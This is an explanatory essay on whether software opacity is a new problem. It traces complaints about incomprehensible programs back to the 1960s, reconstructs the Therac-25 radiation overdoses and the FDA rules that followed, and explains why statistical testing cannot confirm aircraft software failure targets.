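# Is Opacity a New Problem? Explaining Complex Software in Aviation, Cars and Medical Devices

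## What opacity and explanation mean for safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces, opens a car's throttle or sets a radiation machine's dose. Over several decades, engineers and regulators have developed methods for deciding whether such software is safe enough to use. They designed most of these methods for conventional software, whose instructions people wrote or a tool generated from human-written models. Manufacturers now also want to use learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

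Critics often call learned components black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but can't say why one led to the other. This complaint usually assumes that somebody understood earlier software. The writer Kathrin Passig collected examples of this assumption in an essay for Eurozine, where she argues that hardly anyone fully understood the older systems either. In July 2016 The Verge ran a headline saying that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was creating computer systems that we don't fully understand, and in the same year Scientific American wrote that we "no longer" fully understand why algorithms decide as they do.

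Whether she is right has practical consequences. If regulators have long accepted software that no single person understood, their methods may also work for learned components, perhaps with more tests and paperwork. If the opacity of learned components is new in kind, those methods may depend on something a trained network lacks. A certificate for such a network would then mean much less than one for older software, and the people relying on it would have no way to know this.

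### Who demands an explanation, and of what

A system is opaque to a person who cannot explain its behaviour, whether because of secrecy, lack of expertise, the system's size or the way it was made. Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is looking at a system and what they want to do, and so is not a property of the system alone. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it.

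An explanation demand is a requirement that someone account for a system. For safety-critical software there are three, and different people make them.

The design demand comes from a regulator before the product enters service. The regulator asks what the system should do, how its parts do it, and why anyone should believe that they will. This demand covers everything the system might do, including things it has never done, and the usual answer is a large body of documents.

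The incident demand comes from an accident investigator or a court that wants to know why the system did what it did on one occasion. They need a record of what the system received and did, and someone who can reconstruct the steps in between. A general account of the design isn't enough. Blame and compensation often depend on the answer, which is one reason opacity worried people early on. Rosenberg quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who supervised the thesis, as complaining that responsibility had evaporated because humans no longer answered for what the machine said.

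During operation, the demand for explanation comes from a pilot, driver, nurse or patient who wants to know what the system is doing now and whether to let it continue. The answer has to come in time, and in terms the person can act on. Rosenberg writes that people who cannot get an answer must either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically.

A manufacturer can meet one of these demands and fail another. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) gives the example of online advertising. It is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement at a given time, yet companies keep paying for these systems because they can measure that the systems are profitable. The companies can partly meet the design demand but barely meet the incident demand. This matters little for an advertisement, but it would matter a great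 deal to an investigator trying to find out why an aircraft dived.

An explanation can also satisfy the person who asked for it without being true. Passig describes a research program from 2016 that identifies birds in photographs and adds a justification, such as that the bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One system identifies the bird, and a second then picks a description to match the name. The justification doesn't describe how the program reached its answer, although it reads as if it does. An investigator would be better off with no explanation than with one like this, because it hides that the real explanation is missing.

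### The vocabulary of certification

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a product meets the safety rules. The word also loosely covers regulators' clearance and approval of medical devices, although the legal terms differ.

A regulator can hardly read all the code in an airliner, so certification relies on assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before anyone uses it. Assurance starts from requirements, which are written statements of what a system or part must do that someone can check it against. "The controls shall respond well" doesn't work as a requirement, because two engineers could disagree about whether the controls comply and have no way to settle it.

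According to Kroll, designers in safety-critical fields begin with invariants, properties that must always hold, and derive requirements from them. In his example, aircraft designers might want a pilot's movement of a control always to produce a certain physical response in the control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer the aircraft. They might therefore require several actuators (the devices that move the panels) for each surface, so that if one fails, the others can still move it.

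Traceability means documented links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back. In the actuator example, one link might run from the requirement to the code that detects a failed actuator and shifts the load to the others. Another would run to a test in which an engineer disables one actuator and measures how the surface responds. The links back are just as important, because a reviewer should be able to find the requirement for any piece of code. If there isn't one, the code may do something that nobody asked for. DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, calls for such links.

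A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The evidence may not apply to another use. A drug pump that is safe on a hospital ward, with nurses nearby, could be dangerous in a patient's home.

Some of the argument for safety need not depend on understanding the software. An interlock is a device, often mechanical or electrical, that prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands. One example is a switch that cuts off a radiation beam when someone opens the treatment room door. Engineers can check the switch thoroughly even if they don't understand the program that controls the beam. This makes interlocks a simple and fairly good way of dealing with opacity, as long as someone can say in advance which actions are dangerous.

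### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how people reason and the scale and manner in which machines work. Burrell applied the third to machine learning, in which a program may weigh a huge number of variables at once in combinations that match no human concept. But software that does not use machine learning can also be opaque in any of these ways.

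Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to remedy, because companies can disclose their code, and a regulator may be able to require them to. Passig points out that outsiders generally cannot see the code of commercial products, whether or not the products use machine learning. She quotes Jessa Jones, who repairs Apple devices for a living and works out how they function without help from the manufacturer. Jones says her training in molecular genetics is good preparation because that field also deals with things that are too small to see and come without a manual.

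Software can be opaque because its users lack technical literacy. In a conversation that Der Spiegel (1987) published between two computer scientists, Weizenbaum and Klaus Haefner, the magazine's interviewer imagines the head of a small plumbing business who goes to a computer shop for something to handle the accounts and comes out with a standard software package and a 300-page manual. The people who wrote the program could explain it, but the plumber still can't tell what it is doing. Experts can close this gap for others, which is partly why regulators employ them.

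To illustrate the mismatch of scale, Passig suggests a chess program with no machine learning, only a tree of every possible move. Every branch follows from the rules of chess, so each step is trivial to understand on its own. But to check the program by hand, someone would have to print out the tree and follow roughly 10¹²⁰ games with a pencil. A simple learned chess program would be easy to comprehend by comparison. No computer could store such a tree, but the thought experiment separates the effect of size from the effect of learning. Kroll notes that fundamental mathematical limits can also make software difficult or impossible to examine, even when it does not learn from data, although he thinks designers can avoid building systems that run into these limits.

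Disclosure and expertise do little to reduce opacity that comes from a mismatch between a system's scale and what people can follow. A regulator could have all the code and many specialists and still be unable to follow it all. So when people ask whether the opacity of AI is new, they are mostly asking about this source of opacity.

### An old complaint

Computer scientists were saying that nobody understood their programs almost as soon as there were programs worth understanding, but they disagreed about the cause.

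The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attributed the problem to the speed of machines. He allowed that people may eventually comprehend every element of a machine's behaviour. But a machine that works much faster than a person may finish its task long before anyone has grasped what it was doing, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this with a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Such cases fail to meet the operation demand because an explanation that exists, or could exist, does not reach the person in charge in time.

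Wiener's article is weaker evidence than it looks that opacity is older than learned software, because his main example is a checkers program that learned. Its programmer gave it a list of factors to consider, and from time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and worked out which weighting of the factors went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener took that as proof that the program had escaped its maker's full control. His argument from speed, however, does not depend on learning and would apply to any machine that acts faster than its operator can.

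In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Marvin Minsky (1967), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, attributed the loss of understanding to the way programs grow. He wanted to show that programming is a flexible medium, in which people can set a computer to work on ideas they have only half worked out. He mentioned the loss only as a side effect.

He described three ways it happens. In a large program, the programmer writes many procedures that can call one another. One of his examples is a question-answering program with a procedure that acts like a small court. When the word "has" appears, the procedure uses information the program has already stored to decide whether it means "owns" or "has as a part". With many such courts in one program, the programmer knows the principles of each but has only a sketchy idea of when they will call each other.

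Minsky also discusses patches, using the example of a program for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. When the missionaries got eaten, the program's author added an instruction that rejected certain moves. He could do this without knowing much about how the rest of the program measured progress, or whether an earlier patch would prevent the new one from ever taking effect. If a missionary was eaten anyway, a newcomer could study the whole program and fix it properly, or guess at the trouble and add another patch. After enough patches, Minsky wrote, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Several people may also patch the same program from different terminals. Minsky wrote "There isn't any one programmer" in answer to the common claim that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do.

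Even a very short program can be less clear than it appears. Minsky prints one of eight lines, which he credits to Isaac Newton, for approximating a square root. Each line is obvious, but it takes a mathematical analysis to show that the loop will ever reach an acceptable answer and stop. (In the revised text that circulates online, the last line prints the wrong variable, the leftover error instead of the root. It is an easy slip to miss.)

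Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. In the passages that Passig quotes, he attributes the incomprehension to the programs' size and the departure of the people who wrote them. Teams build big systems over many years. By the time a system comes into use, most of the original programmers have left, and no single person or small team can understand its inner workings any more. He thought that nobody can then know the criteria on which the system's decisions rest. He also thought that such systems can only grow, because nobody dares to change those criteria. A substantial modification by people who don't understand the system is very likely to break it, perhaps beyond repair.

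Weizenbaum's example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy from Berlin with about ten thousand lines of Fortran. In 1987 he said he didn't think anyone could ever properly comprehend programs of that sort. Globus was small by later standards. By Passig's figures, an average iPhone app of 2013 was about five times as long, and the Hubble space telescope has two million lines. But Weizenbaum's point was more about history than length. He said that large systems are the product of their past, which is no longer available to the people who have to run them. Better record-keeping, including traceability, might at least reduce this problem.

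In the Der Spiegel conversation, the interviewer remarked that programmers often cannot check through the complicated operations of programs they wrote themselves, so they treat the program as a black box and ask only what result a given input produces. Haefner, the optimist about computers in the discussion, agreed. He said that people kept building systems so complicated that nobody could understand them any longer, and that a computer that behaves unpredictably is dangerous. Minsky and Weizenbaum had already made these arguments, so the exchange is useful mainly because it shows how ordinary the idea had become by the time it reached a general news magazine.

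Passig adds two causes of her own. The first is that even the simplest program relies on a body of other people's code larger than the program itself, in libraries, translators and layers that handle display and storage. The second is bugs, which she thinks no amount of care will eliminate. Kroll disagrees about bugs. He accepts that software has far more defects than other engineered products, but calls this a choice and observes that complex aviation systems still come with robust guarantees of safety or performance.

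Rosenberg reviewed the technical remedies for opaque software from the 1970s, including mathematical proofs that a program is correct and stricter rules for structuring code. Rosenberg concluded that, for the most part, they make programs easier to understand but leave the larger system, including the people who design and use it, as obscure as before.

These complaints show that software could be hard to understand before neural networks, but they don't settle whether that opacity is the same as the opacity of neural networks. Except for Wiener's checkers player, the programs people complained about contained only rules that people had written, even if they had since forgotten why they wrote them.

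### Written code and trained networks

Passig illustrates the difference with a small example from her own work. In 2008 she wrote a program to recognise spammers on Twitter. It checked each account against a series of yes-or-no questions: whether more than 17 of the last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of them were replies, and whether the description included words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and an account with three or more points counted as a spammer. People can ask her why the limit is 17.

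With machine learning, a programmer may start from the same questions but doesn't decide how much each should count. The computer assigns a number to each question, tests the numbers on accounts that people have already labelled as spam or not spam, adjusts them when the answers are wrong, and tries again. The programmer keeps whichever numbers work. The only explanation for why one question counts 2.3 times as much as another is that this value gave good results on the examples.

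A neural network takes this much further. It multiplies the input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the process through many layers. A network may have millions or billions of weights. People write the code for the arithmetic and for the training procedure, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the ones people want. Often nobody chooses the questions, because the weights come to represent the useful features of an image or a sound during training. An engineer with the file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but won't find a weight that somebody put there for a stated purpose.

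Some people think the opacity of such a network differs only in degree from that of older software. People stopped fully understanding large programs long ago, and engineers coped by specifying what the programs should do, testing them hard, keeping records and limiting the damage they could cause. On this view, engineers can do the same with networks. Kroll broadly agrees, since he holds that no system is wholly inscrutable. Others think the difference is one of kind. The media theorist Felix Stalder, whom Passig quotes, says people can test self-learning algorithms by experiment but can no longer understand them logically. A patient reviewer could hope to recover the reason for a line of old code, even after its author had retired, and compare it with a requirement, but a single weight in a network never had such a reason. People who hold the first view tend to reply that certification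 was always about whether the whole system behaves as it should, while those who hold the second tend to say it was also about the reasons for the parts.

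## The Therac-25 overdoses and the rules for medical software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and for much of that time neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals could explain the injuries. A person had written its software, so the case is a good test of the idea that, before machine learning, somebody understood how a program worked. There was no official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits, letters and government records.

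### Six overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the finished machine in late 1982. Five hospitals in the United States and six in Canada installed one.

The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that made the dose even. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the path of the beam. It also had a field-light position, in which a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. The basic danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong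 position.

AECL and the French company CGR had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines for convenience, and had kept those machines' hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and left out some of the interlocks, so the machine relied mainly on software to make sure the turntable was in the right place.

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates from Leveson and Turner's account. They warn that nobody can determine the exact figures, because the fault produced very different doses on different machines.

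| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | None; AECL said the fault that the hospital's physicist suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | AECL suspected a faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure, but much less than in 1987 | AECL said an overdose was impossible; the hospital settled on "cause unknown" |
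| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | AECL said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | More than 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | A software fault, which the hospital's physicist managed to reproduce |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A different software fault |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The man injured at Yakima in 1987, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm.

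AECL's response to the Hamilton accident made the later accidents harder to recognise. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. AECL changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. But it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it could not be sure of the cause.

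When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff looked for causes other than the accelerator. They X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. They later wrote that, after such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault. In February 1986, AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton. A month later, an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital in Tyler that the machine couldn't overdose a patient. The hospital had an independent firm check for electrical faults, found none, and put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the next overdose.

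### The race condition at Tyler

In March, the operator at Tyler had typed "x" for X-rays, out of habit, for a patient who needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed the return key several times to skip the other entries, which were correct. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. Since it often stopped for harmless reasons, she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor had no power that day and the audio monitor didn't work.

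After the same operator saw the same message in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer couldn't produce it until Hager told him to type faster.

The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. The software's tasks shared variables in memory, with no reliable way of coordinating their use. An overdose came about as follows:

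1. The operator entered X-ray mode and moved down to the last line of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One task used one of the bytes to position the turntable, while the data-entry routine used the other to look up the settings for the beam.
2. The data-entry routine loaded the X-ray settings and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds, because it set several magnets in turn and ran a delay routine for each.
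3. The delay routine looked for edits only while a particular flag was on, and it turned the flag off at the end of its first run. During the later delays, it therefore missed any edit.
4. Within the eight seconds, the operator moved up, changed the mode to electrons and returned to the last line. The screen displayed the correction and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.
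5. The data-entry routine then checked whether the operator had finished. The variable it used recorded only that the cursor had reached the last line at some point, which it had. The software moved on to the next phase and apparently never compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

The patient received the strong beam without the target and filter that X-ray treatment needed. The radiation was too intense for the instruments that measured the dose, so they read low and the operator saw an underdose reading. Leveson and Turner base this explanation on AECL's description for the FDA and say it leaves some questions open.

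AECL corrected the fault by keeping the flag on until all the magnets were set. It also added a variable that recorded whether the cursor was still on the last line.

### The counter overflow at Yakima

The January 1987 overdose at Yakima happened later in the setup. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment.

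While the machine waited for the setup to finish, one routine ran several hundred times. Each time, it added one to a variable, and another task checked the turntable unless that variable was zero.

The variable occupied one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brings it back to 0, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the command during one of those passes. The beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position, where there was no target and nothing to spread the electrons. The prescription was for 86 rads in total. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

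A programmer can understand either fault in a few minutes once someone points it out, but ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal it. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, noted that both accidents required the operator to act within a very narrow time window, and that such machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

### Why nobody could explain the machine

One programmer wrote the software over several years in assembly language, a notation close to the processor's instructions. It grew out of the Therac-6 program, which dated from 1972. The programmer left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, the AECL employees who testified couldn't give any information about his education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question him.

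He had apparently left very little documentation. In 1986 an FDA reviewer complained about the lack of software specifications and a test plan. The Yakima counter looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know what it was for, and without a written requirement that the software check the turntable before every treatment, a reviewer would have had nothing to compare it with.

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, left any remaining ones out of the analysis, and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random disturbances. They gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. At Tyler, a programming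 error of the kind they had left out caused the computer to combine the beam settings of one mode with the turntable position of another.

The evidence from testing was also weaker than it sounded. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned him, he explained that he meant "2,700 hours of use". In a deposition, he said AECL had done a small amount of software testing on a simulator and otherwise tested the machine as a whole.

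The people who used the machine had no better way of finding out what it was doing. The operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes. At Tyler, a sheet on the side of the machine listed Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices*, a version of the case that Leveson later published in a book, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. At another clinic, the machine reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, too many for an operator to handle each one as an emergency and still see more than a few patients.

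Investigators had no record of what had happened inside the computer. The hospital in Marietta did not even have a printout of the treatment, because the printout feature was off. When users later asked for a log and the source code, AECL replied that the memory was too small for a log and refused to release the code.

The Therac-20 had contained a related bug all along. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that beginners were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on, which protected patients but also hid the bug. Anyone who judged the software by its injury record would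 have credited it with safety that the hardware provided.

The program's size explains only part of this. It ran on a minicomputer with 32K of memory, and once Hager could produce the fault at will, AECL traced it to particular instructions. Secrecy, poor records and AECL's confidence that the software could not be the cause explain more. Still, even this small program was hard to inspect. A consultant AECL later hired to examine the code couldn't establish high confidence in the parts that spread the beam and selected its energy. The final safety report attributed this to the code's complexity, its many variables and the limited time. Nobody has determined which software errors, if any, caused the accidents at Marietta and Hamilton or the first one at Yakima.

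### What the FDA asked for

Before the Therac-25 went on sale, the FDA had required only a premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This procedure suited new versions of familiar machines, but the main change in the Therac-25 was that software replaced proven safety hardware.

On 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler overdose, AECL wrote to its customers telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape as a temporary remedy. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

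AECL's first corrective plan, in June, had six items, including a software fix for the Tyler fault and a new circuit to shut off the beam. The FDA accepted the general direction but asked for evidence about the whole program. It wanted revised requirements, a description of how AECL developed its software, an analysis of how the changes would affect other parts, and a documented test plan. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". It also claimed that its corrective plan would improve safety by many orders of magnitude.

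The first revision, in November, added twelve software changes and a test plan. The FDA then required the machine to suspend treatment fully after any fault in measuring the dose, so that an operator could no longer continue by pressing one key. The agency also wanted warnings that operators could understand, checks that AECL had copied the software exactly, and rigorous tests after every future modification. In its second revision, on 22 December, AECL agreed to make the machine suspend treatment after these faults and to provide meaningful messages. The overdose at Yakima happened less than four weeks later.

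By then the FDA had spent months reviewing corrections to a program that contained a fault nobody had suspected. In an internal memo in February 1987, the director of its radiological products division wrote that his centre could not find every way the software might fail. He expected the planned corrections to fix the Tyler problem but wasn't convinced that the software had no other dangerous errors. The FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Canada's health authorities also told AECL to advise against using the machine.

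After the Hamilton accident, a consultant to the hospital there had proposed an independent position sensor in September 1985, and Canadian officials had asked for an independent interlock that November, but AECL had installed neither.

The third revision followed in March 1987. That month, users, regulators and AECL met and agreed on a list of changes in a single day. AECL sent the fourth revision in May, and the FDA approved it subject to final test results and an independent safety analysis. But a reviewer found that AECL's test data appeared to show that the editing fix did not work. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test. The fifth and final revision is dated 21 July 1987, and hospitals could resume routine treatment in August.

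The final plan corrected the known faults and made more than twenty other software changes. It also added protection that did not depend on the software. One circuit stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and another prevented it from starting with the turntable in the field-light or an intermediate position. A separate sensor showed the operator the turntable's exact position. Miller wrote that the FDA couldn't be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic results. So the FDA allowed hospitals to use the machine again without a complete explanation of its program.

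### The rules that followed

Leveson and Turner report that after the accidents the FDA improved its system for reporting incidents and extended its procedures and guidelines to software. There is less evidence linking particular rules to the Therac-25.

The Marietta accident had exposed a gap in the reporting rules. In 1985 only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries, and the FDA seems to have learned of the Marietta overdose only after those in Tyler. A 1990 change in the law required hospitals to report too. Congress also had wider reasons for concern. In 1989 the head of its audit office had testified that the FDA knew of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

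In September 1987, two months after AECL's final revision, the FDA published a draft policy on computer products. Despite the timing, the draft may not have been connected to the Therac-25, because it mainly concerned which stand-alone programs counted as medical devices. The Therac-25's software was part of an accelerator that the FDA already regulated.

The guidance for FDA reviewers that followed in 1991 more closely resembles the demands on AECL. Horn (1991), in *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software*, summarised how officials explained it to industry that October. Reviewers sorted devices into minor, moderate and major risk. For a device that measured urinary function, they would probably accept a detailed development plan and sound methods. For a pacemaker programmer, which could kill a patient if it failed, they would examine all the validation results and demand a thorough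 hazard analysis. The FDA approved no particular method, so a manufacturer could not be sure in advance that its evidence would be enough. Horn described this attention to software as new at the FDA. AECL had faced similar questions in 1986, but only after its machine had injured people.

In 1996, the FDA issued a regulation requiring design controls. Manufacturers had to plan a design, write down its requirements, verify that the design met them, hold reviews, and validate the device, including its software. The FDA justified the rule with a study of recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, which attributed about 44 percent of the quality problems to design errors. Another study, of software recalls up to 1991, attributed more than 90 percent to design errors. The Therac-25 recall falls within these years, but the FDA based its case on the recalls as a whole.

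The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explained how manufacturers could comply. It defined software validation as confirming with objective evidence that the specifications fit the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. This includes tracing software requirements back to those of the whole device. Because developers can't test forever, the FDA treated validation largely as a matter of reaching a level of confidence appropriate to the risk.

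The FDA also reports in the guidance that it attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 (7.7 percent) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79 percent), a change made after the product first went on sale had introduced the defect. This fits Minsky's worry about programmers who patch what they no longer understand, although the figures don't show how well the programmers knew the code. The figures also support the FDA's insistence that AECL repeat its tests after every modification.

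IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, came out in 2006, almost two decades after the Therac-25 recall. It covers both standalone software and software inside a device. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which combines the original text with an amendment, excludes the validation and final release of the device itself, so a company could follow the standard and still have to show by other means that its product is fit for use.

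Manufacturers sort their software into classes A, B and C by the harm that a failure could cause, and do the most work for class C. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the classification takes account of harm that remains after risk controls. The code shared by the Therac-20 and Therac-25 might therefore have belonged in a lower class on the Therac-20, which had interlocks. When manufacturers choose a class, they must also assume that the probability of a software failure is 1, whereas AECL's analysts had used a figure of 10⁻¹¹.

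The current edition of the standard is still Edition 1.1, the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, reported in July 2026 that the standards body had withdrawn an earlier attempt at a second edition around the start of 2022. A new draft had drawn almost 1,500 comments, and another draft was due. The official forecast for publication is October 2028, but the institute thinks 2029 may be more realistic. In April 2026 DIN published a correction to the German version of the existing text as *Medical device software* (2026).

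The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documents the agency recommends that manufacturers send before a device goes on sale, including a risk management file, software requirements, architecture diagrams, test evidence, a version history and a list of unresolved faults. Some of these are close to what the FDA had to extract from AECL revision by revision. The guidance replaced a 2005 version and cites IEC 62304 as a useful standard. Separate FDA policies cover machine-learned software. A new quality regulation, in effect since February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The regulation no longer uses the term "design controls", but ISO 13485 covers their elements.

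Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, called the FDA's original response to the accidents impressive but its later follow-through weak. She objected that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly, although most accidents involving software come from wrong or missing requirements. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. A manufacturer could trace every line of a program to a requirement and still build a dangerous machine if nobody had required that the strong beam stay off until the turntable was in place.

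## Why testing alone cannot show that flight software is safe

AECL offered 2,700 hours of use as evidence that the Therac-25's software was sound. How many hours are enough depends on how rare failures have to be. For airliners, regulators have set a numerical limit on the failure rate that is so low that no manufacturer can confirm it by running the software and counting failures.

### The target of one in a billion

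The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sort failures by their consequences. The worst are catastrophic failure conditions, which in the FAA's wording "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". These must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. Under the agencies' guidance, a failure is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. As a numerical guide, the agencies suggest a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

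*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, there are 100 such conditions per aircraft. Over the life of the fleet, that gives 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours in which one condition or another could occur. To keep any of them from occurring, each must have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

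The accident record leads to the same figure. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. That gives 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour from all systems together, or 10⁻⁹ from each failure condition when divided equally among 100 of them.

Both calculations rest on round numbers, and Rushby points out that some of them are out of date. Manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of a single type, and airlines fly them more hours a year and keep them longer. With 1,000 aircraft and the other assumptions unchanged, 100 conditions that each just met the target would produce about ten catastrophic failures over the life of the type. The target is therefore a convention, and the original argument would now call for a stricter one. The regulators describe the current target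 as an aid to engineering judgement.

### How long a test would take

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is either correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the inputs it receives during a flight, and a faulty program fails when one of them triggers the fault. If each input has a probability p of triggering the fault, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

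Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The mean time to failure is then about 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers treat the program as a black box and run one copy under realistic conditions until it fails, they can expect to wait about 1.14 million years. Ten copies would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure is also a poor basis for estimating a rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Relaxing the requirement to 10⁻⁹ per hour would divide all these times by ten, but a test with one copy would still take more than 100,000 years.

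A manufacturer might instead hope to show that the software ran for a long time without failing. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) therefore says that one needs 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no worse than 10⁻ˣ per hour. For 99 percent confidence, one needs 4.6 × 10ˣ hours.

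For the aircraft target, that means three billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Boeing's count of 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide. If every one of them flew 3,000 hours a year with the same program on board, the test would take about 37 years, and nobody could change the program during that time.

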